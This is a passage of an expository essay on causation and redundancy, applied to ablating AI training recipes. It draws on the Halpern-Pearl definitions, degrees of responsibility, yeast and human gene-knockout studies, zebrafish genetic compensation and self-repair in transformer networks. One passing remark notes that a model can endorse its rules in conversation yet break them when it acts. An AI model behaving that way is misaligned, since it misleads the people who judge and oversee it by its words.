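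*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced condition 2 with a simpler one. One may still hold other variables fixed while removing the candidate cause, but only at their actual values. In late preemption, Billy's rock actually missed, so one may hold $BH$ at 0. Removing Suzy's throw then leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so the definition does not count it as a cause.

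When the rocks hit simultaneously, the new rule gives a different answer from the old one. Because Billy actually threw, we can no longer suppose that he didn't when testing Suzy's throw alone, and removing only her throw changes nothing. The bottle survives only if both throws are removed, so the cause is the combination $ST=1\land BT=1$, and each throw is part of a cause. Halpern sees this as an advantage because it distinguishes this case from one in which breaking the bottle takes both rocks, where each throw is a cause by itself. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense.

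### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give a yes or a no, but redundancy comes in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure how far an event is from being decisive. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Its degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and an event that is not a cause at all gets 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing one vote does nothing, but if five other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and the remaining votes for the winner would each have been decisive. So $k=5$, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each of the six has a responsibility of 1. In a 1001–0 victory, the figure falls to 1/501.

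The formula also works for a recipe in which any $t$ of $n$ ingredients are enough. An ingredient becomes decisive once $n-t$ of the others are removed, so its responsibility is $1/(n-t+1)$. In the earlier example, where any two of three suffice, this is 1/2. Leave-one-out and add-one-in tests both gave zero there because neither involves removing an ingredient from a recipe with exactly two.

These responsibility scores are not shares of credit, because they don't add up to a fixed total. Eleven voters at 1/6 add up to almost 2, and six voters at 1 add up to 6, whereas Shapley values always sum to the total gain. The scores also don't measure how much each cause contributes. In one example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), voters control blocks of votes, and a voter with a single vote has a responsibility of 1/2 beside a voter with 1,000. The paper reaches this figure by letting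 the voter with 1,000 votes split them evenly, which counts as one change and makes the single vote decisive.

Engineers may want each component to have a low degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure, while a system with three interchangeable components at 1/3 each can survive the loss of any two. Defence in depth applies the same idea to alignment.

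### Whether each overdetermining cause is a cause

Under the modified definition, the simultaneous throws are one joint cause with two parts. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) calls this kind of view collectivism and argues for individualism, the view that each throw is a cause in its own right.

Schaffer's first argument is that each throw does everything people expect of a cause. Knowing that Suzy threw is enough to predict that the glass will break, and her throw explains why it did. If she had thrown harder, it would have broken more violently. A court would hold each vandal responsible and would not accept the other's rock as an excuse. The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that neither throw raises the probability of the break, because the other has already made it certain. Schaffer replies that undisputed causes can also fail to raise the probability of their effects. A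 weak thrower who throws first, and so stops a strong one from throwing, may lower the chance that the window breaks and still be the person who broke it.

Schaffer also appeals to the path from cause to effect. Suzy's and Billy's rocks both travel without interruption from hand to glass. Most theories of preemption rely on this kind of fact to explain why the successful thrower is a cause and the backup isn't. A collectivist could answer that causes normally make a difference, and that neither throw alone does. But this rule of thumb already fails in cases of preemption, where there is a backup, so Schaffer gives the unbroken path more weight.

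He also asks what each rock does on the collectivist view. If it does nothing, the pair's power to break the window has no source. If each rock supplies part of the force, that part was enough to break the window alone, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't count. His last argument is that intuitions vary with wording, since people tend to see one cause in "a firing squad" and nine in "nine riflemen". An individualist can explain the intuition that there is one cause by which causes the speaker has chosen to discuss, while collectivists have no comparable explanation for the intuition that there are nine.

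Overdetermination is more common than the example of two rocks landing together suggests. Schaffer points out that when one large rock breaks a window, its left and right halves may each have been heavy enough to break it alone. Engineers also overdetermine things deliberately, for example by using ten columns to hold up a roof that needs five. Overlap in a training recipe is usually deliberate too, as when a developer puts examples from the same safety datasets into two stages.

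Schaffer's case seems stronger to the extent that a "cause" is supposed to explain an outcome, because citing a joint cause doesn't explain what its members contributed. But if an ablation finds no effect from removing either ingredient alone, neither view supports the conclusion that both were useless. A collectivist still has to remove both before judging the pair.

### Objections to structural equations

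The verdicts depend on which variables the model includes. A model with only $ST$, $BT$ and $BS$ represents late preemption and overdetermination the same way, and it needs $SH$ and $BH$ to distinguish them. Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire. If the model has separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both, the lightning and the match each become a cause under the modified definition. He defends this by arguing that someone who includes those variables cares how the fire happened. Hitchcock observes that a story doesn't specify which model to use, and philosophers have not agreed on what makes a model suitable.

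Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the available alternatives. In the poisoning example, Dyrkolbotn supposes that Julie's only alternative to giving a full dose was giving half. Jane's half dose then becomes part of a cause under the modified definition, because Bob survives only if both women give less. If Julie could also have given nothing, her choice alone decides whether he lives, and Jane's dose is no longer part of a cause, even though both women acted the same way in both versions. Similarly, in an ablation, a researcher who can only halve a dataset may reach a different verdict about the other ingredients than one who can delete it.

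Two situations can also share the same equations and still call for different judgements. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as the equation for two simultaneous rock throws. Most people would call both throws causes but deny that the antidote saved anyone. A filter for malicious documents is a similar case when the training corpus contains none. The filter is a precaution and has nothing to do with how the model turns out. Some philosophers add information about what is normal to distinguish such cases, but others doubt that normality is clear enough to settle them.

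Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, raise a different objection, based on switches. A signaller flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The train would have arrived either way, so the flip did not cause its arrival. But if we hold fixed that the train did not take the left track and then remove the flip, the train cannot reach the station. The definition therefore counts the flip as a cause, by the same step that correctly identified Suzy in the preemption cases. If a developer picked one of two equally good safety datasets, the definition would count the choice between them as a cause of the model's good behaviour. Andreas and Günther avoid the problem with a different theory, which deletes information about what happened and checks whether the candidate cause is enough to bring the effect back.

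Hitchcock concludes that no existing definition of "the cause" matches all of people's judgements about particular events. He does not think this undermines causal models, because they can predict the effects of an intervention without such a definition. Ablation research mostly needs these predictions.

### From single events to kinds of training run

All of these theories concern single events, such as whether thirty years of smoking caused David's cancer. Philosophers call this actual or token causation, and distinguish it from general or type causation, as in "smoking causes cancer". A recipe ablation mainly concerns type causation, because its conclusion is about recipes. Nobody can repeat a particular training run with a single change and be sure that chance would otherwise play out the same way.

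Testing under contingencies survives the move, because it needs only interventions. "Suppose Billy hadn't thrown" becomes "train without the other ingredient". In a recipe with two ingredients, the original Halpern-Pearl test then amounts to an add-one-in comparison: take the other ingredient out, and see whether this one makes a difference. In a larger recipe, the contingency can be any subset $S$ of the other ingredients, and the test is whether

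$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

differs from zero for at least one of them. The modified definition corresponds to joint removal, since it looks for the smallest group of ingredients whose absence changes the outcome. Both point to training runs that the usual ablation table leaves out.

The theories also assume that an outcome either happens or doesn't, whereas an ablation measures a rate. One way to connect the two is to treat each test case as its own bottle. Take the earlier recipe in which two ingredients each stop 90% of failures independently. Each ingredient passes the but-for test in only 9% of cases, which is its leave-one-out effect. In the 81% where both ingredients work, it has a responsibility of 1/2, so its average responsibility is much larger:

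$$0.09\times 1+0.81\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.495$$

The two averages sum to 0.99, the whole gain, and each equals the ingredient's Shapley value. This match does not hold in general, as the election figures show. The calculation also assumes that the same cases would fail in every run, but a new random seed can change which ones do. Lewis allowed for chance by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause, and repeated training runs can provide an estimate of that. Most structural-equation accounts assume no chance is involved.

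Final outcomes alone don't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In all three rock examples, the bottle shatters unless Suzy and Billy are both absent. Likewise, a researcher who trained a separate model on each possible combination of ingredients, and looked only at the finished models, would get identical tables for an ingredient that produced half the effect and for one that was an unused backup. To tell them apart, the researcher has to examine what happened during training, just as the rock examples need the variables $SH$ and $BH$ to represent the intermediate events.

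### When an early stage leaves a later one nothing to change

Training happens in stages, so one ingredient often gets to work before another. Suppose that midtraining documents already teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and that a later preference round would have taught it the same thing. Let $M$ and $P$ be 1 if the recipe includes each of them. Let $K$ be 1 if the model already refuses when the preference round begins, $D$ be 1 if that round is what makes it refuse, and $R$ be 1 if the finished model refuses. Then

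$$K=M,\qquad D=P\land\lnot K,\qquad R=K\lor D$$

With both ingredients in the recipe, $K=1$ and $D=0$, because there is nothing for the preference round to correct. The model still refuses if the developer removes the midtraining documents, which changes $K$ to 0 and $D$ to 1, or removes the preference round, which leaves $K$ at 1. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore zero, as it would be if the two stages had both caused the refusal.

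The equations have the same form as those for the rock that arrives late, but the timing is that of early preemption, because the preference round's effect is blocked before the finished model answers anyone. If we hold $D$ at its actual value of 0 and remove the midtraining documents, then $R=0$, so the documents are a cause of the refusals. Removing the preference round while holding $K$ at 1 changes nothing, so the round is not a cause. A researcher can check this by testing the model just before the preference round. If it already refuses as often as the finished model, the round probably added little to the refusals. A later section describes an experiment that measured models at more than one stage.

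How completely an early stage preempts a later one depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. A token at 99% gets a push of 0.01, and a token at 10% gets a push of 0.9. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer's score with the score the model was expected to get, so if every sampled answer is a refusal and all of them score the same, the scores provide no training signal. DPO's loss measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so at first it pushes just as hard on a preference the model already has as on one it lacks. A DPO round may therefore strengthen a behaviour that an earlier stage installed, which is closer to overdetermination than to preemption.

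A later stage can also take over from an earlier one. If the preference round overwrites whatever midtraining taught, the finished model's refusals come from the preference round, even though the model was already refusing before it. Testing the model between stages would then wrongly credit midtraining. Lewis's idea of varying a cause instead of deleting it suggests training the two stages towards conflicting behaviours, as in the case of the major and the sergeant, and seeing which behaviour the finished model shows. The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues came close to this, and a small amount of contrary fine-tuning data overrode much of the rest. However, the result may not carry over to stages that agree, because the later stage then has less to change.

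These distinctions matter little to a developer who only wants to know what is safe to remove, since removing both stages loses the refusals in every version. They do matter for explaining where the behaviour came from. If the developer could swap the two stages, and each still worked equally well in its new place, the ablation table would stay the same, but the preference round would install the refusals and the midtraining documents would become the unused backup.

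## Gene knockouts that show no effect

A gene knockout is the biological counterpart of a recipe ablation. A geneticist deletes one gene, lets the organism grow without it and looks for a difference, just as a researcher leaves out one ingredient and retrains the model. Biologists have knocked out nearly every gene in baker's yeast, and most of the knockouts seem to make little difference.

Tong, Evangelista and colleagues (2001) reported in *Systematic Genetic Analysis with Ordered Arrays of Yeast Deletion Mutants* that more than 80% of yeast's roughly 6,200 genes can be deleted individually without killing the cell. Yeast can live with either one or two copies of each chromosome. In the standard test, researchers delete one of a gene's two copies, let the cell produce single-copy offspring, and check whether the offspring that inherited the deletion survive. By this test, about 1,100 genes,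 or 18%, are essential, according to van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020) in *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*.

Even whether a gene is essential depends on the rest of the genome. Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched huge populations of yeast for cells that could live without a particular essential gene. For 124 of the 728 genes they tested (17%), they found cells in which a change elsewhere in the genome had made the gene unnecessary.

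Growth is a more demanding measure than survival, but about two-thirds of deletion strains still show little or no growth defect in a rich medium. Geneticists can delete two genes at once to test whether one backs up the other, like the two safety ingredients in the opening example. The results point to a backup for only a minority of the knockouts that show no effect.

### Building and scoring double mutants

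Six thousand genes make about 18 million pairs, far too many to delete by hand. Tong and colleagues therefore developed an automated method, the synthetic genetic array. It starts with a query strain, in which a gene for resistance to one drug replaces the gene of interest. The researchers cross this strain with an array of about 4,700 others, each missing a different gene and carrying resistance to a second drug. The crossed cells produce single-copy offspring, some of which inherit both deletions. Only these double mutants survive on both drugs, and the size of each colony indicates how well they grow.

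Fitness is the growth of a mutant relative to normal yeast, which scores 1. If two deletions act independently, the fitness of the double mutant should be the product of the two single-mutant values. A genetic interaction is a departure from that expectation:

$$\varepsilon_{ij}=f_{ij}-f_i f_j$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the fitness values of the two single mutants, and $f_{ij}$ is the fitness of the double mutant. Suppose that one deletion reduces fitness to 0.9 and another to 0.8. The expected fitness of the double mutant is then 0.72. If it has a fitness of 0.40 instead, the interaction is −0.32, well below the usual cutoff of −0.08 for a harmful (or negative) interaction. The table compares this example with three others, all with invented figures.

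| Relation between the two genes | First deletion alone | Second deletion alone | Expected together | Observed together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Each partly covers for the other | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| Each fully covers for the other in a vital job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both necessary for the same job | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | +0.24 |

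In the third case, which geneticists call synthetic lethality, the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both together. The fourth case resembles removing the reward model and the RL stage that uses it, since once one is gone, removing the other does no further damage.

Whether two ingredients interact depends partly on the scale of measurement. In the earlier recipe with two independent ingredients, removing either one reduces the score from 99% to 90%, a relative fitness of 0.91. Multiplying the two fitness values gives an expected fitness of 0.83 for the model without both ingredients, but that model scores zero, so the interaction is −0.83. The same ingredients don't interact when the measure is the failure rate, because each removal multiplies that rate by ten whether or not the other ingredient is present. A researcher who reports an interaction therefore has to state what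 they would have expected without one.

### Half a million harmful pairs

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, used this method to build about 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast genes. They found about 550,000 pairs in which the double mutant did worse than expected and about 350,000 in which it did better. Since a cell cannot survive the complete loss of an essential gene, they weakened those genes instead, using versions that work poorly at higher temperatures. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

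Some pairs of mutations leave a cell better off than expected. Quanta Magazine's *Why Some Genetic Miscues Are Helpful* describes a mutated protein that still works a little, but the cell's disposal system normally destroys it. A second mutation that stops the system from destroying the protein can keep the cell alive.

Two deletions can make each other worse without either gene being able to do the other's job, so the 550,000 harmful pairs can't all be counted as backups. Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017) faced this problem when they tried to count redundant pathways in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*. They selected pairs of silent genes that interacted harmfully and whose single deletions rarely mattered in other conditions, and estimated that about 70% of these pairs would be false positives.

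That figure falls to about 8% if the genes must also have few harmful interactions with anything else. The reasoning is that a gene with a complete substitute should interact with that substitute and almost nothing else, because the substitute does its job whichever other genes are missing.

### How many silent genes have a duplicate that covers for them

Duplicated genes are the obvious place to look for backups, because they begin as identical copies. In *Backup without redundancy*, Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007) studied 90 yeast genes with exactly one duplicate and 300 with none. Deletion had little or no effect on growth for 67% of the duplicated genes and 47% of the others. So 17 more duplicated genes could be deleted with little or no effect than expected if having a duplicate made no difference. For the same number of these genes, deleting both the gene and its copy did more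 harm than the two single deletions would predict. This match is good evidence that backup explains the excess.

But 42 of the 59 duplicated genes whose deletion showed no effect had no such interaction, and nearly half of the genes without a duplicate also showed no effect when deleted. Ihmels and colleagues concluded that duplicates account for only about 25% of yeast's ability to tolerate deletions. Earlier estimates ranged from about 20% to 60%.

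Even the duplicates that compensated for each other's loss did so only within limits. They had about as many harmful interactions with other genes as the rest did, whereas a gene that its copy could fully replace should be harmless to delete even when a third gene is missing. Deleting one of these duplicates also slowed growth in some other environments. Ihmels and colleagues therefore distinguish backup from genuine redundancy, because a gene may compensate for the loss of its copy in a favorable laboratory medium and still have a separate role.

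Musso, Costanzo and colleagues (2008), in *The extensive and condition-dependent nature of epistasis among whole-genome duplicates in yeast*, tested a larger set of duplicate genes, which arose when an ancestor of yeast doubled its whole genome. In 140 of 399 pairs (35%), the genes buffered each other under standard conditions, meaning that the double mutant grew worse than expected from the single mutants. The 35% is a share of duplicate pairs, so it is compatible with the 25% estimate, which is a share of all silent deletions, including those of genes with no duplicate.

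The count depended heavily on the method of measurement. A test on solid minimal medium found 69 buffering pairs, and precise growth curves in a rich liquid medium found 119, but only 48 pairs appeared in both. Either experiment alone would have missed many of the 140 pairs found in total.

### When removing both copies is still not enough

A double deletion can also show little effect if a third gene helps do the same job. In *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2020) therefore deleted duplicates singly and in pairs, and combined each of these deletions with mutations in about 1,200 other genes. They chose 240 duplicate pairs that yeast can survive without and examined roughly 540,000 double and 260,000 triple mutants.

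Suppose that genes A and B are duplicates and C is some other gene. If A and B still do the same job, removing A and C together should do no special harm, because B is still there. The harm should appear only when all three are missing. If A and B have developed different jobs, removing A and C may already be enough to cause trouble. For each duplicate pair, Kuzmin and colleagues calculated

$$\text{trigenic fraction}=\frac{\text{harmful three-gene interactions}}{\text{harmful two-gene and three-gene interactions}}$$

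where a three-gene interaction is a defect beyond what the single and double mutants predict. A high fraction suggests that the copies still overlap.

They could calculate it reliably for 161 pairs. About a third (47 pairs) had high fractions and so appeared redundant, while the other 114 had mostly diverged. MRS3 and MRS4, from the first group, both carry iron into the mitochondria and had a fraction of about 0.85. SKI7 and HBS1, from the second, both respond to ribosomes that have stalled while reading a genetic message, but they recognise different kinds of stall and start different repairs.

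The true share of redundant duplicates could be higher, because Kuzmin and colleagues had to leave out pairs whose joint deletion kills the cell. Those pairs include the clearest cases of two copies sharing an essential function. About a third of the harmful three-gene interactions linked genes with no known two-gene interaction, so a map based only on pairs would have missed those connections.

Similarly, a researcher who removes two safety ingredients together and sees no change can't yet conclude that they are useless, because a third may compensate for the loss of both.

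### Conditions and measures that hide an effect

Some genes have no backup but aren't needed in a typical experiment. For example, yeast needs certain genes to divide its chromosomes when it makes spores, but it doesn't make spores in rich medium. Deleting such a gene looks harmless until the researcher changes the conditions. *Multiple Genetic Interaction Experiments Provide Complementary Information Useful for Gene Function Prediction* (2012) summarises evidence that most yeast genes show no defect in rich medium when deleted, but do show one in at least one other environment.

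A more sensitive measure also detects effects that growth misses. Amini and colleagues compared the 66% of deletion strains that were silent by growth with a set of 1,484 strains in which other researchers had measured the activity of every gene. They counted a strain as silent if no more than three genes changed substantially in activity, and 53% of the strains qualified. The two figures cover different sets of genes, so the drop is not purely an effect of the more sensitive measure. Still, a cell can grow at the usual rate after its internal workings have changed, much as a model can endorse its rules in conversation but break them when it acts.

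Amini and colleagues then tried to explain all 784 silent strains in that set. They attributed 17% to duplicates, 12% to alternative pathways and the remaining 71% to conditions that nobody had tested. The criteria for the first two figures were deliberately strict. A pair counted as redundant only if both genes were silent in the main experiment and their deletions rarely slowed growth across 278 other conditions. Partial redundancy didn't count.

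The 71% is much less secure because it is what was left over. Amini and colleagues did not find a condition in which each of those 554 genes mattered. The group includes genes with a partial substitute and genes whose duplicate was not among the 1,484, and it may include genes whose effects were too small to detect. The study is good evidence that complete backup explains a minority of silent knockouts, but weaker evidence that untested conditions explain nearly all the rest.

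Conditions can also determine whether two genes back each other up. When Musso and colleagues put the 259 apparently non-buffering pairs under five kinds of stress, they confirmed 10 more cases of buffering. One pair mattered only in very salty medium. In yeast metabolism, most synthetic interactions appear only under certain nutrient conditions, partly because one gene can compensate for another on some nutrients but not others.

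A later and broader experiment found more stability. Costanzo, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental robustness of the global yeast genetic interaction network*, scored 30,000 gene pairs in 14 conditions, including an alternative food source and several drugs. More than 90% of the interactions already on the standard map persisted, and only 7% of interactions were new, according to *Cells are more resilient to environmental changes than previously thought* from IRB Barcelona, a biomedical institute that took part in the work.

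Genetic interactions may change more under more extreme conditions. *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* (2020) reported no significant correlation between results from yeast with limited or no nutrients and the standard map. The two experiments used different assays, which could explain some of the disagreement, but agreement was poor even among interactions that were significant in both. The 2021 sample is the better guide to yeast genes in general, since its gene pairs spanned all major biological processes, but it is weaker evidence about starving cells, which have to survive without growing.

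### Paired knockouts in human cells

Human cells also tolerate the loss of most genes. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) knocked out 17,724 genes one at a time in a cultured human cell line. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which a short guide sequence directs a cutting enzyme to a chosen gene. Only about 22% of the knockouts significantly changed the cells' fitness.

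Researchers tested about 4 million gene pairs and found roughly 89,000 interactions. According to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), this first map covers about 2.5% of all possible human gene pairs, so most pairs in which one gene might back up the other remain untested.

Changing the growth medium explained very few of the silent knockouts. Only 38 genes, about 0.2%, had clearly different effects in rich and minimal medium. But both tests used the same type of cell growing in a dish, so a gene that helps the heart to beat or the immune system to recognise an infection could still appear useless in both.

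Smaller experiments show clear cases of one gene backing up another. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* (2025) tested two pairs of duplicate genes, CNOT7 with CNOT8 and ASF1A with ASF1B. Losing one gene of a pair had little or no effect on growth, but losing both significantly reduced growth and survival. For the single knockouts, the researchers also cut an unrelated, nonessential gene, so every cell received two cuts. This control has the same purpose as replacing removed training data with neutral text.

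According to *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* (2024), single knockouts did not show that the MEK and ERK proteins are critical for cancer cells. Each protein comes in closely related versions, and one can make up for the loss of another. Drugs that block several versions at once can kill the cells. A researcher who relied on the single-knockout results would have dismissed a useful drug target.

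Duplication doesn't reliably show which genes back each other up in human cells either. The vast majority of duplicates do not compensate for each other's loss, according to *BaCoN (Balanced Correlation Network) improves prediction of gene buffering* (2025), and some genes that are not duplicates do compensate for each other. The best-known pair of this second kind is BRCA1 and PARP1. A cell can survive the loss of either gene alone but dies without both, so drugs that block PARP1 can help patients whose tumours have lost BRCA1.

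A pair of genes may also matter more in some cells than in others. Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) tested pairs involved in growth signalling and DNA repair in eight cancer cell lines, in *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*. Some pairs were lethal across the cell lines, while others were lethal only in certain types of cell.

### Five explanations for a null result

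A knockout with no visible effect has at least five possible explanations, and a single result can't distinguish them. Each predicts a different result in a further experiment.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A duplicate gene covers the loss | Deleting both copies does much more harm than the single deletions predict, and each single deletion remains harmless in other conditions |
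| An alternative pathway covers the loss | Deleting the gene together with an unrelated gene does unexpected harm, and experiments show that the two genes support the same process by different routes |
| The gene matters in an untested condition | The single deletion does harm when the environment changes |
| The measure is too insensitive | In the same environment, a finer measure or more repetitions reveal an effect of the single deletion |
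| The gene has no function | No deletion, alone or in combination, has an effect in any condition or on any measure |

The last explanation is the hardest to establish, because no experiment covers every combination and condition. Repeated null results make it more plausible, especially if the experiments were sensitive enough to detect the effects of other genes.

A gene knockout can show no effect for several reasons at once. The duplicates that Ihmels and colleagues studied had a backup in rich medium and a separate function in other environments, so either deleting both copies or changing the environment would reveal an effect. *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels* (2010) found that a few yeast genes produce more protein when their duplicate is missing, so the backup may also increase its output after a knockout.

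The same explanations apply to training ingredients. A developer who has kept the model trained without one ingredient can test it under new conditions or with finer measures, and doesn't need to train anything new. But looking for a backup requires at least one new training run that leaves out both the original ingredient and the suspected backup.

### Where the comparison with training recipes fails

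Natural selection shaped the yeast genome, whereas engineers put together a training recipe. This difference affects how plausible each explanation is before anyone runs an experiment.

Perfect redundancy tends not to last in a genome. If one copy of a gene can do everything, the other can pick up damaging mutations without harming the organism and eventually disappear. Yeast's ancestor doubled its genome about 100 million years ago, and only 551 duplicate pairs remain. Kuzmin and colleagues suggest that some surviving pairs still overlap because their functions are too entangled to separate completely. By contrast, a duplicate dataset stays in a training recipe until somebody decides to drop it. Fully redundant ingredients could therefore be more common in recipes than fully redundant genes are in yeast.

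Useless ingredients could also be more common in training recipes than in genomes. A gene's survival over millions of years is some evidence that losing it is harmful in some conditions, so biologists have good reason to keep looking for an effect after a null result. A dataset may be in a recipe only because an earlier recipe included it, so its presence is much weaker evidence that it does anything.

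Backup may also arise as a side effect of selection for something else. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that genes that protect yeast against changes in its environment also tend to protect it against mutations. Selection for surviving heat or hunger may therefore have made the genome more tolerant of deletions. Developers might likewise create overlap by accident when they add varied training data to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations.

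Experiments on yeast are cheap to repeat, but there are many genes to test. The standard map took more than 15 years and tens of millions of dollars, according to IRB Barcelona. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that, even with eight colonies for each combination, they detected only about 60% of true interactions, and that about a quarter of those they reported were false.

Unlike genomes, training recipes have few pairs to test, but each test can take a lot of compute. Ten ingredients make only 45 pairs, so testing the full recipe, each single removal and each paired removal would take 56 training runs. At the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues gave for one pretraining run, that would be about 1.1 million chip-hours if every run started from scratch, with no repeats to measure noise. Ingredients from later stages would take far less compute to test, because all the runs could start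 from the same pretrained model.

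## Compensation that begins after a part is removed

A backup that hides the effect of a removal may have been working all along, or it may have started working because the part was removed. Only the second case is compensation. Researchers can measure an already active backup in the intact system, but they may see no sign of one that hasn't started. How researchers remove the part can also matter, because some methods trigger compensation and others don't.

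Two zebrafish muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*, show the difference between redundancy and compensation. Fish without a working *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, and researchers can rescue them by supplying extra *smyd1a*, but the fish don't raise *smyd1a* activity on their own. The review *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* therefore describes the genes as functionally redundant but not as a case of genetic compensation.

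### Mutants that are healthier than knockdowns

A knockout permanently changes a gene's DNA, while a knockdown temporarily blocks the gene's product without changing the DNA. Knockdowns often use a morpholino, a synthetic strand that stops the cell from making protein from the gene's messenger RNA. For many zebrafish genes, the knockdown caused severe defects while the knockout caused none. Biologists suspected that the defects came from the morpholinos being toxic.

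*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) tested this suspicion on *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels. Embryos with the knockdown had badly formed vessels, but mutants grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% had even a small brain haemorrhage.

The researchers then injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutant copy of *egfl7*. Of 32 embryos with damaged vessels, 17 had two normal copies of the gene, 12 had one and 3 had none. If the morpholino were merely toxic, it would have harmed all three groups equally, and the numbers would have been about 8, 16 and 8. At half the dose, only one of 42 damaged embryos had no normal copy. The morpholino did most of its harm by blocking *egfl7*, so it had little effect on fish that already lacked the gene.

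To find out how the mutants coped, Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants, and it shares an important domain with the missing protein. Three *emilin* genes were more active in mutants but not in knockdowns, and injecting *emilin* RNA rescued a significant proportion of the knockdown embryos. This is good evidence that the rise in *emilin* activity at least partly protected the mutants.

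El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found that the destruction of a mutated gene's messenger RNA, rather than the loss of its protein, triggers compensation. Many knockout mutations put a premature stop signal in the messenger RNA, and cells destroy RNA with this fault. The destruction somehow raises the activity of genes with similar sequences.

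Several experiments supported this account. Giving mutants working RNA for the missing protein did not stop the response, but disabling the machinery that destroys faulty RNA did. Injecting unstable RNA into embryos with intact genes started the response, but injecting a version that resisted decay did not. *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), published in the same month, described a more detailed mechanism involving proteins that help to activate genes.

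El-Brolosy and colleagues also made mutants that produced little or no RNA from a gene, by deleting either the whole gene or the DNA that switches it on. Most of these mutants didn't compensate, and they showed defects that compensation had hidden in the earlier mutants. Fish without the *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects and a smaller rise in *emilin* activity. Both kinds of mutant lacked a working protein, so the difference came from how the researchers had disabled the gene.

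This kind of compensation isn't universal. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, reports that toxicity often does explain why knockdowns look worse than mutants, and that compensation can depend on the animal's age. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human nerve-cell precursors early in their development but not later. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* reported that in worms the same process can lower the activity of related genes instead of raising it. To establish compensation, a biologist has to measure the suspected backup with and without the removal.

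### Self-repair in a trained network

A component ablation doesn't change a network's weights, so the network can't learn a replacement. Later layers can still respond, because they receive different input once an earlier part is removed.

Researchers first noticed this compensation in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified attention heads that copied the correct name to the output. When they switched these heads off, other heads, which they called backup heads, did more of the copying.

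McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the response with tools from causal inference. Their outcome was a logit, the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that score when later parts are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other part is held at its original value. The difference between them is the compensation effect:

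$$\text{compensation effect}=\text{total effect}-\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and switching it off lowers the score by only 0.2. The compensation effect is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts offset three-fifths of the expected loss.

The table uses invented figures to show how these measures separate self-repair from plain redundancy. In each case the intact model favours the right answer by a margin of 4, and a researcher switches off part A.

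| Situation | Direct effect | Compensation effect | Total effect | Margin after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other part can do A's job | −5 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| Part B does the same job and carries on as before | −3 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Part B does more once A is gone | −3 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| A and B both feed a later unit that is already at its maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who recorded only whether the answer was right would see no effect in the last three rows. The compensation effect shows that only the third row involves self-repair. In the fourth, part A looks exactly like a part that does nothing, and the researcher would have to switch off B as well to tell the two apart.

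The compensation effect is the net change across later parts. If removing A makes one later part gain 2 and another, which relied on A, lose 2, the effect is zero even though some repair occurred. It therefore helps to look at each later part individually.

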